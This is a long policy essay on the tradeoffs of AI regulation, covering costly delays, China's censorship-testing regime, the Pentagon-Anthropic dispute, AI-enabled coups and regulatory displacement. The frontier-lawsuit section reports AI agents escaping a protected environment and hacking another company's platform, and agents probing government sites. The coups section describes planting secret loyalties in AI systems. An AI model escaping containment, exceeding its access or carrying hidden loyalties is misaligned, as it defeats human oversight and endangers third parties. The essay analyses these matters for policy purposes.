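Suppose that 40,000 people die on a country's roads each year. This is close to the American figure, which according to IIHS, a road-safety institute funded by insurers, was nearly 43,000 in 2022 and has since declined. A new driving system is 20% safer than people and would drive 10% of all miles. It would save

40,000 × 0.10 × 0.20 = 800 lives a year,

so a five-year delay would cost 4,000 lives. Changing the assumptions changes the result a great deal:

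- If the system is 90% safer, the delay costs 18,000 lives.
- If it drives mainly on roads where the death rate is half the average, the delay costs 2,000.
- If it turns out to be 20% more dangerous than people, the delay saves 4,000.

Ten percent of all miles driven in America is roughly 1,500 times what Waymo drives now, since its cars cover more than 4 million miles a week and Americans drive about 3.2 trillion a year. Banning Waymo's current fleet for a year would lead to two or three additional deaths at most. Nearly all the harm from a ban comes from stopping the fleet's growth, which makes that harm even less visible.

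### Italy's ban on ChatGPT

At the end of March 2023, Italy's data protection authority ordered OpenAI to stop processing Italians' personal data, and OpenAI blocked ChatGPT in the country for about a month. Because the ban was sudden and applied only to Italy, researchers could compare Italians with other Europeans before and after it.

In an early study, *The Unintended Consequences of Censoring Digital Technology*, Kreitmeir and Raschky (2023) tracked more than 8,000 professional users of GitHub, a website where programmers store and share code. Italians' output fell by about 50% in the first two business days after Italy banned ChatGPT, then recovered. More people also turned to tools to get around national blocks.

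A larger study by the same economists a year later, *The Heterogeneous Productivity Effects of Generative AI* (Kreitmeir and Raschky, 2024), complicates that finding. It followed more than 36,000 users. Without ChatGPT, experienced programmers became less productive at routine tasks, but less experienced programmers briefly produced more and better code. The less experienced programmers may have been relying on poor suggestions from the models of early 2023. Current models are much stronger, so a similar ban today could have a very different effect.

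Investors seem to have expected losses from the ban. Olin Business School's *A cautionary tale* (2023) reports that the ban hurt companies, based on researchers' comparison of the share prices of Italian companies in different industries while it was in force. But a fall in share prices shows what investors feared, and a month is too short to reveal much about lasting damage.

None of these studies measures the privacy that Italians gained. OpenAI restored the service after publishing more information about how it uses personal data and giving people a way to object to that use. If those changes were valuable, the month-long ban may have been justified. The ban was also much easier to reverse than the delays in RAND's model, because the authority had told OpenAI what it needed to change.

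### Illinois's limits on AI therapy

In August 2025, Illinois banned the use of AI for therapy and therapeutic decisions. According to the law firm Baker Botts, licensed therapists may still use it for administrative work such as scheduling and billing, and for support such as keeping records and analysing anonymised data. The stated purpose of the Illinois General Assembly's *Wellness and Oversight for Psychological Resources Act* is to protect people who seek therapy from unqualified providers. Another aim, quoted in Data Privacy and Security Insider (2025), is "protecting the jobs of Illinois' thousands of qualified behavioral health providers". A rule that protects jobs can stay in force long after the evidence on safety has changed, though the quoted aim does not prove that therapists captured the legislature.

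Trials suggest that AI therapy can help. In 2025, researchers at Dartmouth College published a trial of Therabot, a therapy chatbot they had designed, with 210 adults who had depression, anxiety or a high risk of an eating disorder. Over a few weeks, symptoms of depression fell by 51% on average among users with that diagnosis, more than among untreated people on a waiting list. The trial did not test whether Therabot was as good as a therapist, and staff watched the conversations and intervened when necessary.

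The evidence of harm is less direct. In a four-week trial of nearly 1,000 people, MIT and OpenAI researchers found that those who used ChatGPT most were lonelier and more dependent on it by the end. This may be because lonely people use chatbots more, and the trial did not test therapy. Eight states sued OpenAI in October 2026, alleging that ChatGPT had coached users, including teenagers, to harm themselves or others, according to Claims Journal's *OpenAI, Google, Anthropic Hit With Lawsuit Seeking Halt to Frontier AI Development* (2026). Courts have not yet ruled on the allegations.

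A scripted version of the chatbot Tessa reduced worries about weight and body shape in a trial with 700 women at risk of eating disorders. The US National Eating Disorders Association later offered Tessa to the public, but withdrew it in 2023 after users reported that it was giving them dieting advice. The company running it had added generative AI since the trial. A regulator would therefore have to approve a particular version of a chatbot and check it again after major changes.

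Illinois chose a simpler rule, which regulates therapy according to who or what provides it. A chatbot cannot be approved on the basis of good trial results, as a drug can. The Act's restrictions also concern services offered as therapy, so a company selling a general chatbot has a good argument that its product is exempt, even if thousands of customers discuss suicidal thoughts with it. The law could keep a tested and supervised product out of Illinois while people there confide in untested ones. Letting licensed clinics use chatbots that had passed a trial, with a human on call, would probably help more patients, and it would produce the evidence Illinois needs to decide whether its ban is right.

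### When waiting is worth the cost

Under the precautionary principle, a government may act against a serious danger before it has proof. In the Rio Declaration of 1992, governments agreed that scientific uncertainty was not a reason to postpone cost-effective measures against serious or irreversible environmental damage. Stronger versions of the principle require anyone introducing something new to show first that it is safe.

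In *Laws of Fear* (2005), the legal scholar Cass Sunstein argues that the strong version of the precautionary principle gives no guidance because regulating and not regulating both carry risks. Driverless cars may crash because of software failures, but banning them leaves people exposed to drunk and tired drivers, so a government that took the principle literally could neither allow nor ban them. He thinks the principle seems useful only because people notice new and vivid dangers and overlook familiar ones. Sunstein supports extra precaution against catastrophic and irreversible harm, provided that governments take the costs of that precaution into account.

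Irreversibility matters because it determines whether a government can act on what it learns. Suppose there is a 70% chance that the driving system in the earlier example is 20% safer than human drivers and a 30% chance that it is 20% more dangerous. One year of public use or private testing would show which is true. The table gives the expected number of lives saved over five years.

| Policy | Expected lives saved |
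|---|---|
| Release now, with no way to withdraw it | 1,600 |
| Test privately for a year, then release it only if it is safer | 2,240 |
| Release now, and withdraw it after a year if it is more dangerous | 2,560 |
| Ban it for five years | 0 |

Of the four policies, a release that officials can undo is best, followed by testing first, an irreversible release, and the five-year ban. The ban is worst because it postpones the benefits without producing any information. If the chance that the system is safer falls below 50%, testing first becomes the best policy.

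Special caution is justified only for harms that take away society's chance to correct its mistake. Irreversibility alone is too broad a test, because every death is irreversible, including deaths caused by delay. A government can take a fleet of cars off the road or suspend a chatbot after the first signs of trouble, but it cannot recall an engineered pathogen that is spreading between people. Cars and chatbots therefore suit a staged release, in which a small number go into use first and permission to expand depends on how many injuries are recorded.

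### The lawsuit to halt frontier development

On 12 November 2026, Public Citizen and three other non-profit organisations asked a court in San Francisco to stop Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX's AI division from building more capable AI. According to EconoTimes' *California Nonprofits Seek Court Limits on More Capable AI Systems* (2026), they want one order barring the companies from developing or deploying any system more capable than their best on the day of filing, and another barring them from letting AI systems autonomously conduct or direct research toward more capable ones. In *Four Nonprofits Sue OpenAI, Google, Meta, Anthropic, and SpaceXAI*, Ngugi (2026) describes the aim as a ceiling on how capable commercial AI may become.

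*Advocacy groups sue AI giants to freeze new models* (Swenson, 2026) explains that the groups rely on a California law against unfair competition and allege that the companies endanger public health and interfere with property such as computer systems. Much of Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026) consists of the companies' own warnings. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has put the chance that AI's future goes "really, really badly" at about 25%. The complaint also describes a July incident in which hundreds of AI agents escaped a protected environment at OpenAI and hacked another company's platform, and OpenAI did not find out for days.

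The orders would leave existing models in use, including those in today's diagnostic tools and driverless cars, but would block whatever better models could do, such as finding new treatments. Suppose a one-year halt delayed medical advances that would have saved 500,000 people. With about 8 billion people alive, the halt would save as many lives on average if it lowered the chance of human extinction by 1 in 16,000. Anyone who takes a figure like Amodei's seriously would find the halt well worthwhile, though his figure also covers outcomes less terrible than extinction.

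This arithmetic would justify banning nearly anything that somebody could link to a tiny chance of extinction, so the plaintiffs need good reason to think that these particular orders would lower the risk. Sunstein's objection applies here too. The orders would bind five companies, and less careful developers elsewhere could catch up. Computing power would also keep getting cheaper during a halt, so progress might be more sudden when the halt ended. But safety researchers would have more time to study existing models before facing stronger ones, and the July incident suggests that there is much left to study.

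Whether a halt brings information depends partly on what would end it. The first order, as EconoTimes reports it, sets a ceiling without saying what the companies could do to get it lifted, although a court can change an injunction when circumstances change. Other plaintiffs have asked for conditions. Claims Journal reports that Florida wants to bar OpenAI from developing new models without outside oversight. The eight states suing over self-harm also want to stop OpenAI from developing self-improving models unless it can ensure that the models are aligned with human values. OpenAI set its own condition in September, when it paused training for the second time in three months. *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites* (Condon, 2026) reports that the company said it would resume only when confident that it had additional safeguards. OpenAI itself decides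 when it has met that condition, but a court could assign such a decision to someone independent.

The ceiling is also imprecise. A model that was better at reading X-rays and no better at hacking would presumably count as more capable, so the ceiling could block it for no gain in safety. If it stayed in place unchanged for years, it would probably become a precautionary freeze. The order against autonomous AI research is better aimed, because it targets the process that the plaintiffs think is most likely to put AI beyond human control. It would still let people develop medical models, though more slowly. A judge could grant that order alone and set a date for the companies to show what they had learned about controlling their systems.

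## AI rules that strengthen those in power

Some AI rules achieve what their makers want and leave the public with less power over those makers. This is political entrenchment, the use of government powers to make it harder for people to criticise, constrain or replace those who govern them. It resembles regulatory capture, but it benefits the government rather than an industry. Officials who keep a useful diagnostic system out of hospitals to protect patients, by contrast, fail at their own goal.

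### How entrenchment differs from ordinary content law

Nearly every country restricts some of what people may publish, and most of these restrictions do not entrench those in power. For example, a ban on faked video of a candidate announcing her withdrawal protects voters from deception, unlike a ban on genuine video of her taking a bribe, which would protect only the candidate.

Ordinary content law prevents harm to particular people, such as fraud victims and children, or to voters' ability to choose. It binds officials as well as everyone else, and someone independent of them settles disputed cases. An entrenching rule protects office-holders or their system of government from true statements and honest opinions, and they or their appointees decide what breaks it. Because one law can do both, the test has to apply to individual provisions and to how officials use them. For example, officials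 may use a ban on "false information" to remove a post promoting a fake cancer cure, and later to remove an accurate report about a minister.

The usual instruments of AI governance suit either purpose.

| Instrument | Used for safety | Used for control |
|---|---|---|
| Registration | Officials know whom to call after an accident | Officials turn away developers whose models discuss the opposition |
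| Testing before release | Models must refuse to help make a pathogen | Models must refuse to discuss a massacre |
| Duty to monitor users | Companies report customers who plan an attack | Companies report customers who plan a protest |
| Labels on AI output | Viewers recognise a faked video | Police trace an anonymous satirist |

The imaginary authority with 900 staff could move from the second column to the third by changing its test questions, without hiring anyone. That is harder when developers can see the questions and appeal to a court that can strike one out, because somebody will probably object to the first political question. A developer may never learn why its model failed if the questions are secret and the regulator's decision is final.

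### China's filing system and its test questions

China uses all four instruments for both purposes. The central government's *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2023) apply to services for the public in mainland China and exempt research and internal use. Article 4 requires providers and users to "uphold the Core Socialist Values". It bans content that incites the overthrow of the socialist system or harms the nation's image, as well as obscenity and content that promotes terrorism or ethnic hatred. It also requires providers to prevent discrimination and respect privacy. Under Article 14, a provider that discovers users breaking the law must act against them, keep records and report to the authorities.

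In China, a generative AI service that could influence public opinion or mobilise people must pass a security assessment and file with the regulator. By 31 October 2026, 1,245 services had completed this filing, according to the Cyberspace Administration of China's *关于发布生成式人工智能服务已备案信息的公告（2026年9月至10月）* (2026). Another 955 applications, which use models already filed by others, had completed a simpler local registration. The number of filed services was 346 in March 2025, according to China Daily's *346 generative AI services filed with Cyberspace Administration of China* (2025). These figures cover only approvals, so they do not show how many services the regulator rejected or why.

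In China, "filing" an AI service works as licensing, though the word suggests a formality. The authorities get access to the model and run their own tests before the service is released, according to Bit Wise's explainer *China's GenAI Content Security Standard*, which is based on a 2024 draft of the standard that developers use to prepare for filing.

The final version, the State Administration for Market Regulation's *Cybersecurity Technology* (2025), took effect on 1 November 2025. It lists 31 risks. Eight come under violations of core socialist values, a category that includes subversion and separatism but also terrorism and pornography. Nine are kinds of discrimination. The other 14 include copyright infringement, invasion of privacy and inaccurate medical information. To check a model against them, a developer builds three sets of questions:

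- At least 2,000 questions cover all 31 risks. In a random sample of at least 1,000, at least 90% of the answers must contain none of the risks.
- At least 500 questions are ones the model should refuse, and must cover the values and discrimination categories. It has to refuse at least 95% of a sample of 300 or more.
- At least 500 questions are ones it should answer, including some about China's political system, history and heroic martyrs. It may refuse no more than 5% of a similar sample.

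With samples of 300, a model fails if it answers more than 15 forbidden questions or refuses more than 15 permitted ones. Because of the third set, a developer can't pass by making its model refuse to discuss China at all. The model has to discuss the political system without saying anything that would count as a violation in the first set, so passing requires approved answers as well as silence.

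The standard is formally a recommendation, and developers run these tests themselves. Bit Wise reports that provincial regulators nevertheless often demand higher scores, and that the technology company NetEase advises developers to show a refusal rate of at least 97%. Bit Wise calls political censorship "the bottom line" of the standard, partly because its compulsory keyword lists cover only the values and discrimination categories. (An earlier technical document also told developers to watch for models that could deceive people or help make weapons, but the draft standard dropped that passage.)

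Users may complain to the authorities about a service, but the measures give a developer no procedure for appealing a rejected filing. Companies can seek a review or sue under general Chinese administrative law, but the Communist Party leads both the courts and the regulator, so a developer has no independent body to appeal to.

### Protection against fraud, deepfakes and harm to minors

Much of this system would be uncontroversial elsewhere. The *Measures for Labeling of AI-Generated Synthetic Content*, which took effect in September 2025, require labels that people can see or hear, such as a caption on a video, and hidden labels in a file's metadata (Inside Privacy, *China Releases New Labeling Requirements for AI-Generated Content*). Someone who gets a video call from a fake relative asking for money is safer if the software can warn that the relative is AI-generated. The EU has required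 hidden marking of some AI output since 2 December 2026, for similar reasons.

Caixin Global's *China Enforces AI Content Labeling Rules to Curb Misuse* (2025) reports that DeepSeek, Douyin and others introduced watermarks, notices or detection tools in response to the Chinese rules. In April 2026 the regulator named three platforms that had broken the labelling rules and ordered them to correct the problem. The larger totals it publishes combine labelling violations with other kinds, so they can't be used to judge whether labels have reduced fraud.

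Labels on AI-generated content can also help governments control speech. Geopolitechs' *China's new rule requiring tech companies to label AI-generated content* cites the law professor Zhang Linghan, who says the labels are meant to limit false and harmful information and make content easier to trace. The tracing that helps police catch a fraudster or an abuser would also help them find whoever made a cartoon of a Party leader.

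China's rules for AI companions, in force since 15 July 2026, combine child protection with political censorship. They bar companions from generating content for minors that could encourage unsafe behaviour or provoke extreme emotional reactions, according to Macau Post Daily's *China regulates AI human-like interaction services to protect minors* (2026). The law firm Latham & Watkins lists other banned content, including "historical nihilism", the official term for accounts of the past that the Communist Party rejects.

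The protective rules don't depend on the political ones. China could delete subversion, separatism and harm to the national image from its list and still require models to avoid pornography, discrimination and bad medical advice. Its government would reply that political disorder harms everyone and that false rumours can start it. That argument supports restricting false incitement to violence, but it doesn't justify a rule against harming the national image, which a true report of corruption can do. The political rules therefore meet the definition of entrenchment, while most of the list does not. A governance index that counts all the rules together can give China a good score for trust and safety.

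### How Chinese models answer political questions

The political scientists Jennifer Pan and Xu Xu measured the result in a 2026 paper in *PNAS Nexus*. They put 145 questions about Chinese politics to four Chinese models and five American ones, and repeated this many times because a model's answers vary. They took the questions from human rights reports, events that China had censored on social media, and Chinese-language Wikipedia pages that the government had blocked individually.

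DeepSeek refused to answer 36% of the questions and Baidu's Ernie Bot 32%, while OpenAI's and Meta's models refused less than 3%. The Chinese models also gave shorter answers and made more factual errors. One described Liu Xiaobo, the dissident who won the Nobel Peace Prize, as a Japanese scientist.

Such an error could be deliberate censorship or an ordinary mistake. The gap could also come entirely from training data, since a model that learns from a censored internet will know less about what the censors removed. To check this, Pan and Xu also asked the questions in English, a language with plenty of uncensored material. The Chinese models still censored more, which suggests that developers' deliberate choices matter too. The study can't separate the effect of the 2023 measures from that of older censorship law, and the models it tested are now old.

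Unlike a refusal, a fluent answer that leaves out the massacre gives the user no sign that anything is missing. A student who uses the same chatbot for chemistry and history has little reason to trust it less on history.

### Misinformation laws around the world

China is an extreme case, but many governments have some of the same powers over online speech. *Beyond Falsehoods 2026* (Abbas, Chesterman and Putra, 2026) examines 409 laws, drafts and policies on false or harmful online information from 1995 to 2025, of which 282 are in force. Governments adopted or proposed 11 in 2016 and 71 in 2025. Most are not specifically about AI, and only 17 of those from 2023 to 2025 mention deepfakes or other synthetic content. But a broad law against false information can also apply to a chatbot's output.

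Of the 409 documents, 70% include fines and 59% include imprisonment. A quarter let a designated body decide whether a statement is true, which is the power most open to political abuse.

Abbas and colleagues combine such features into a Composite Power Index that runs from 0 to 20. A law gets one point for each subject it covers, such as elections or public health. It gets 1 more point if it allows orders to correct content, 2 for removal of content, 3 for fines and 5 for imprisonment. A law that covers two subjects, disinformation and elections, and allows fines and imprisonment therefore scores 2 + 3 + 5 = 10. A law that covers five subjects and allows removal and fines also scores 5 + 2 + 3 = 10, even though it doesn't allow imprisonment. The ranking of regions stayed broadly the same when Abbas and colleagues gave every power equal weight.

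The average score is 12.0 in Asia and the Pacific, 10.3 in Africa, and 6.5 in Western Europe and similar countries. Countries with less political freedom tend to have stronger powers, but the correlation is only −0.35, so differences in freedom account for about 12% of the variation in scores.

The index measures how much governments may do but not whom the law protects, so it can't show which laws entrench those in power. South Korea's 2024 law against sexual deepfakes has some of the harshest penalties in the collection, but it protects the people in the images. A milder law that lets a minister "correct" newspapers during an election campaign could help those in power far more.

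The right of appeal is a better clue. Among laws that let a body decide what is true, 70% expressly provide for review by a court, compared with 40% of the others. In 2024 the Bombay High Court struck down rules that let an official unit identify false information about India's government, and in November 2025 Mongolia's Constitutional Court struck down a criminal ban on false information. But a right of appeal offers little protection where judges depend on the government, and the survey does not measure how often people win.

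The newer laws are more specific. Half of those from 2023 to 2025 address child safety, up from 14% in the previous three years. Governments have mostly kept their older bans on false information, even as they appear to be moving toward ordinary content law.

### The US order on "woke AI"

In July 2025 President Trump signed an executive order called "Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government". It tells federal agencies to buy only language models that are truthful and ideologically neutral, which it calls "nonpartisan tools". It names diversity, equity and inclusion as an ideology that developers must not build into a model's answers. A vendor that breaks these terms and does not fix the problem within a reasonable time can lose its contract and have to pay to take the model out of service. In guidance issued in December 2025, the White House budget office asked vendors for documents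 about their models and a way for users to report biased answers.

The order is very different from China's rules. It covers only what the government buys, so a company can sell any model to everyone else, and a vendor that loses a contract can sue. A government also has a fair interest in not paying for propaganda, and the order as worded would equally rule out a model that praised the president.

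The order still gives the executive a way to influence political speech. Appointees of the president decide whether a model is neutral, and the order's main example of bias is a set of ideas that his opponents tend to favour. Developers usually sell versions of one model to all their customers, so terms meant for civil servants could change the answers that everyone gets. The order would help entrench the administration if agencies penalised vendors for accurate model outputs that embarrass it. One way to check would be to ask a vendor's models the same factual questions about both parties before and after the vendor wins a federal contract.

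### The Defense Department's dispute with Anthropic

Anthropic signed a $200 million contract with the Defense Department in July 2025, but the two later disagreed about terms of use (Press Rundown, *U.S. appeals court upholds Pentagon’s supply chain risk designation of Anthropic*, 2026). Anthropic wanted assurances that the department would not use its Claude models for fully autonomous weapons or mass surveillance within the United States. The department wanted to use them for all lawful purposes. After talks failed in early 2026, the department designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk, which restricts the use of Claude by the military and by defence contractors on Pentagon work.

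The department had relied on two separate legal powers, so Anthropic sued in two courts. In August a federal judge in California ruled against one designation, calling it "unlawful retaliation" (Kelley, 2026, *Judge rules Anthropic supply chain risk designation was ‘illegal and baseless’*). On 25 September an appeals court in Washington upheld the other by two votes to one. The majority found "ample support" for the department's decision (Stanciuc, 2026, *Appeals court upholds Pentagon supply chain risk label on Anthropic*). The second ruling did not overturn the first because it concerned a different legal basis. Anthropic said it disagreed and was considering further review.

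The department has a serious democratic argument that elected leaders should decide how the military uses what it buys, because voters choose those leaders and can remove them, but did not choose Anthropic's managers. An army also has reason to worry about a supplier that might object to a mission halfway through.

The opposing argument is that the department could have bought from another company after the talks failed. Instead, it issued a risk designation that also limited what contractors could use for its work, which gives other suppliers a reason to accept whatever terms it proposes. Allowing "all lawful purposes" also protects people only as far as surveillance law does, and much of that law dates from before software could read and summarise millions of messages.

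On present evidence, the dispute does not meet the definition of entrenchment, because nothing shows that the department wanted to protect the administration from its critics. But mass surveillance is one of the most useful tools for doing that. If penalties like this become routine, there may be no supplier willing to refuse a future government that asks for mass surveillance.

### Police and security exceptions in the EU AI Act

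The EU AI Act does not apply to systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes. It bans the police from identifying faces in public places in real time, except to find missing people and victims of crimes such as trafficking, to prevent an imminent threat to life or a terrorist attack, or to locate suspects in serious crimes listed in the Act. A court or independent authority must approve each use. In an emergency the police may start without approval, but they must apply for it within 24 hours and delete the results if it is refused.

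The police exceptions look like ordinary law, since they protect victims and someone outside the police decides when they apply. The national security exemption is more worrying, because the Act puts no independent check on it and governments have wide discretion over what counts as national security. National law and the European Convention on Human Rights still apply, so protection varies by country.

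Hungary showed how a government might use the remaining gaps. In March 2025 it changed the law to let the authorities ban Pride marches and police use facial recognition to identify people who attended. Attending a banned march was a minor offence, with a fine of up to about €500. That offence is not among the crimes listed in the AI Act, so identifying marchers in real time would break the Act. Identifying them later from recorded images comes under the looser rules for high-risk systems, which don't apply until December 2027. Organisers estimated that well over 100,000 people marched in Budapest that June, and the police later said they would not fine the marchers.

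A ban on a peaceful march, backed by a threat to identify everyone who joins, comes much closer to entrenching those in power than anything in the AI Act does. The Act's fault was that it did not clearly prevent this.

### AI-enabled coups

Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar of the research organisation Forethought describe a far worse outcome in *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025). A coup is an illegal seizure of power, including one by a leader who already holds office. They start from the fact that nobody can seize or hold a country alone. Soldiers have to obey and officials have to keep the state running, and if enough of them refuse, the attempt fails. In Moscow in August 1991, for example, a coup collapsed within three days, partly because army units would not attack the Russian parliament.

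Sufficiently capable AI could do the work of those soldiers and officials, and a leader would then no longer need their consent. Davidson and colleagues identify three ways this could happen:

1. A head of state or company replaces staff with AI systems that are openly loyal to that person.
2. Someone who helps build AI systems gives them a secret loyalty, which stays hidden while armies and ministries adopt them.
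3. A small group has exclusive access to the most capable systems and uses them to plan, hack or design weapons better than everyone else combined.

Strict AI governance could make each of these routes less likely or more likely. Auditors can check AI systems for secret loyalties, and a law can require military AI to refuse illegal orders. But a government that approves every frontier model could reserve the best ones for itself, which is the third route. Davidson and colleagues therefore want developers and governments to share access among several bodies that can check each other.

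Sceptics reply that democracies already have such checks. Courts can block an order, voters can remove a leader, and armies, police forces and intelligence services seldom obey one person in everything. The rulings on Anthropic support this, since a judge found against one of the world's most powerful government departments. Several companies also have models of similar strength, so nobody has exclusive access for long. Robots also cannot yet replace the soldiers needed to occupy a capital.

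This reply is convincing about the present but weaker about the systems that Davidson and colleagues have in mind. Courts need other people to carry out their orders. A group with a decisive lead in AI might also need only weeks to act. Full rulings in the Anthropic case came about half a year after the designation, although judges can issue temporary orders much faster, and a national election may be years away.

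The marchers in Budapest also had a protection that is not in any law. Fining more than 100,000 people would have taken a great deal of police work, and many officers might have disliked doing it. A system that matched each face to an identity card and fined the person automatically would have removed both obstacles. A legislature can preserve these obstacles by requiring a named officer to review and sign every such penalty. This would make ordinary policing slower and more expensive, but officers could still refuse to sign.

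## AI development that moves beyond the reach of the rules

Requiring an officer to sign each penalty protects marchers only if the requirement covers the system that identifies them. AI laws stop at borders and exempt some uses, so developers can also work where the laws do not apply. Abiri (2025), in *Mutually Assured Deregulation*, cites a warning from OpenAI that "regulatory arbitrage", in which companies choose the most lenient country, will push AI development toward places with little oversight. This is an argument about displacement, and it has four premises:

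1. Strict civilian rules raise the cost of developing AI.
2. Exempt venues exist with enough chips, money and talent.
3. Developers in fact move to them because of the rules.
4. The new venue is less well overseen.

Even if all four are true, the rules may still do more good than harm. Suppose that total risk is 1 before the rules, that the rules halve the risk from projects that stay, and that projects that leave become twice as risky as they were. If a share *x* of development leaves, total risk is

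0.5(1 − x) + 2x = 0.5 + 1.5x,

so the rules reduce risk unless more than a third of development leaves. Misdirected governance has no such margin. If its rules do nothing about the main risk, the projects that stay still have their old risk, the total is 1 + x, and any departure makes matters worse.

### What the rules cost a developer

The laws now in force mainly require frontier developers to run evaluations, file reports and maintain security measures, some of which the largest developers already do. These measures cost little compared with a billion-dollar training run, but delaying a release can cost developers much more than the measures themselves. Abiri reports that Baidu had to hold back its Ernie Bot for about six months while Chinese regulators completed a security assessment.

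Abiri, a law professor, argues that well-designed rules can even speed up development. Companies in a British scheme for testing financial products under supervision won approval 40% faster than usual, and IBM cut the time it takes to clear data for use by more than half after adopting data standards. This evidence is weak, because the companies in the British scheme may already have been better prepared and IBM was reporting on its own programme. Abiri also accepts that bad rules are expensive, citing an estimate that the Dodd-Frank Act of 2010 added more than $50 billion a year to American banks' costs.

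The cost of complying with current AI law gives frontier developers little reason to move. A ban or a cap on capabilities would give them a much stronger reason, because they would lose the entire value of the forbidden project if they stayed.

### Four places to go

**Military and intelligence programmes** have the clearest exemption. The EU AI Act excludes systems used "exclusively" for military, defence or national security purposes, whatever type of organisation is involved (Mishcon de Reya, *Article 2*), so the exemption covers private contractors as well as armies. *Recital 24* justifies this partly by the EU treaties, which leave national security to member states, and partly by the international law that governs armed conflict. According to CFG's *Enforcement spotlight* (2026), France, supported by Italy and Sweden, led efforts to widen the exemption to cover AI surveillance of public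 spaces when a government invokes national security.

The word "exclusively" limits the exemption. If an army lends its system to the police or a civilian agency, even temporarily, the Act applies to that use. The Act also applies to systems sold for both military and civilian purposes, so a developer that finds a military customer for its commercial model would still have to give up its civilian customers to escape the Act. *The AI Act National Security Exception*, published on Verfassungsblog, adds that national security is hard to distinguish from public security, which the Act does cover.

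**State-led national projects** would build general-purpose AI under government direction, and the government could exempt them from its own rules. Current public spending is far too low for this. Stanford HAI counts about $20.4 billion in US federal AI contracts and grants from 2013 to 2024, compared with $285.9 billion of private investment in 2025 alone. But Barnett and Scher note that the Manhattan Project and the Apollo Program each cost about half a percent of GDP in their peak years. For the United States today, that would be roughly $150 billion a year. The government could also take over an existing company, along with its chips and staff. Few other countries could afford a comparable project.

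Few of the countries that could offer AI developers lighter rules could also offer them enough chips. One Taiwanese company, TSMC, makes nearly all of the most advanced AI chips, and the United States restricts their export. Abiri cites an estimate that the United States has about ten times as much AI computing infrastructure as China.

**Keeping models inside the company** is the easiest of the four moves because it requires no new chips, money or staff. The developer trains the model where it always has but does not release it. Kwon and Casper (2026) conclude in *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* that the EU Act probably covers most models that companies use internally, because the Act treats integrating a model into a working system as placing it on the market. Andrš (2026), in *You Don't Have to Sell It to Be Bound by It*, likewise warns companies not to assume that unreleased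 models are exempt. California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act require developers to assess risks before using a frontier model "extensively" inside the company, but neither law defines that word.

### Environmental law and factories abroad

Economists have spent decades testing a similar fear, that strict environmental law drives factories abroad. Abiri cites a 2017 review by Antoine Dechezleprêtre and Misato Sato, which found that effects on competitiveness are generally small. An earlier study by the same two economists used energy prices as a stand-in for the cost of climate policy. It found that imports rose by about 0.2% when the gap in industrial energy prices between two countries widened by 10%.

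Researchers have found larger effects in some cases. Rema Hanna found that American multinationals subject to stricter air-pollution rules increased their foreign assets by about 5% and their foreign output by about 9%. Arik Levinson and Scott Taylor studied American trade with Canada and Mexico from 1977 to 1986. For the 20 industries whose regulatory costs rose most steeply, they estimated that those costs increased net imports by an amount equal to more than half of the growth in trade. The average effect can therefore be small even when a few heavily regulated industries move a good deal of production abroad.

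Frontier AI developers could also move abroad if the rules became very strict. A model is easier to ship than steel, since customers can use it over the internet. But a steelmaker that moves abroad can escape pollution law at home and still sell there, while the EU AI Act applies to any model on the European market, wherever it was trained. A developer that moved to escape the Act would also have to give up its European customers.

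### Products withheld from Europe

Developers have withheld or delayed some language models in Europe. GovAI's *Delays to Frontier AI in the EU and UK* covers 375 releases by Meta, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic from June 2018 to May 2026. Of these, 11% reached the EU later than the United States or not at all, and the figure for the UK was 7%. Meta had the highest rate, at about 26% in the EU.

GovAI tentatively attributes 56 of the 68 cases mainly to regulation, especially data protection law, and nine mainly to other causes such as a shortage of computing power. It found no strong evidence that the AI Act had caused any of them, although the study period ended before the Commission could enforce the Act's rules on general-purpose models. It found no delays to publicly released models in the first five months of 2026. *Data protection rules slow LLM rollout in Europe, study says* (Markeviciute,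 2026) reported that the rules were "stalling AI adoption", but GovAI counted releases and did not measure how much Europeans use AI.

Regulators may also dispute the reasons a company gives for a delay. In June 2026 Apple said it would not offer its new Siri AI on iPhones and iPads in the EU. It blamed the Digital Markets Act, a competition law that makes the largest platforms give rivals equal access, and said the European Commission's interpretation of the law would expose users' data. A Commission spokesman replied that the decision was "Apple's and Apple's only" and that the company had merely asked for an 18-month exemption, according to ABC News' *Apple and Brussels blame each other for delaying European Union rollout* (2026). CEPA, a think tank in Washington, reports that many European policymakers suspect companies use such delays to make a political point.

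All of these cases concern product launches. When Anthropic delayed the Claude 3 Opus web app in the EU by 71 days, its researchers and computers did not move, and European programmers could use the model through its developer interface from the first day. Withholding a product may deprive Europeans of something useful, but it is not evidence that frontier research has moved. The evidence about research mostly concerns intentions. Abiri cites a survey in which 43% of British founders said they were considering moving their headquarters abroad, but the organisation that ran it also pointed to shortages of capital and talent.

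### Where companies build data centres

Data centres are a better guide to where developers train models. Many of the largest recent projects are in the United States, including OpenAI's site in Abilene, Texas, and xAI's in Memphis, Tennessee. OpenAI has also announced sites in Abu Dhabi and in Narvik, Norway.

Electricity, finance and speed explain most of these choices. Memphis had an empty factory that xAI could fill with chips within months, and Narvik has cheap hydropower. Norway also applies the GDPR, so a company trying to escape European privacy law would be unlikely to choose it. Abu Dhabi offers money and energy, but the project there needed American permission to import chips. The United States was already far ahead of Europe in data centres before the AI Act took effect. The International Energy Agency estimates that the United States used 45% of the world's data-centre electricity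 in 2024, against 15% for Europe.

Copyright law may be an exception, because whether it applies can depend on where a model is trained. OpenAI told the British government in 2025 that companies choose training locations partly for "regulatory clarity, infrastructure cost, and ease of compliance". The company was lobbying on copyright at the time, and its list includes ordinary business reasons such as infrastructure cost.

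### Oversight in the new venue

Outsiders can rarely judge how well a military programme is overseen, so *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026) left defence out. It notes that exemptions like the EU's recur across its sample and that governments often do not publish the rules that apply instead, so outsiders cannot tell an unpublished rule from no rule.

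Armed forces also have their own strict safety traditions. *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security* (2025) argues that established military standards, had the pilot projects applied them, would easily have exposed the risks of using general-purpose models in defence. Armed forces could therefore test a system's reliability more strictly than a civilian regulator does and still be much less accountable to the public.

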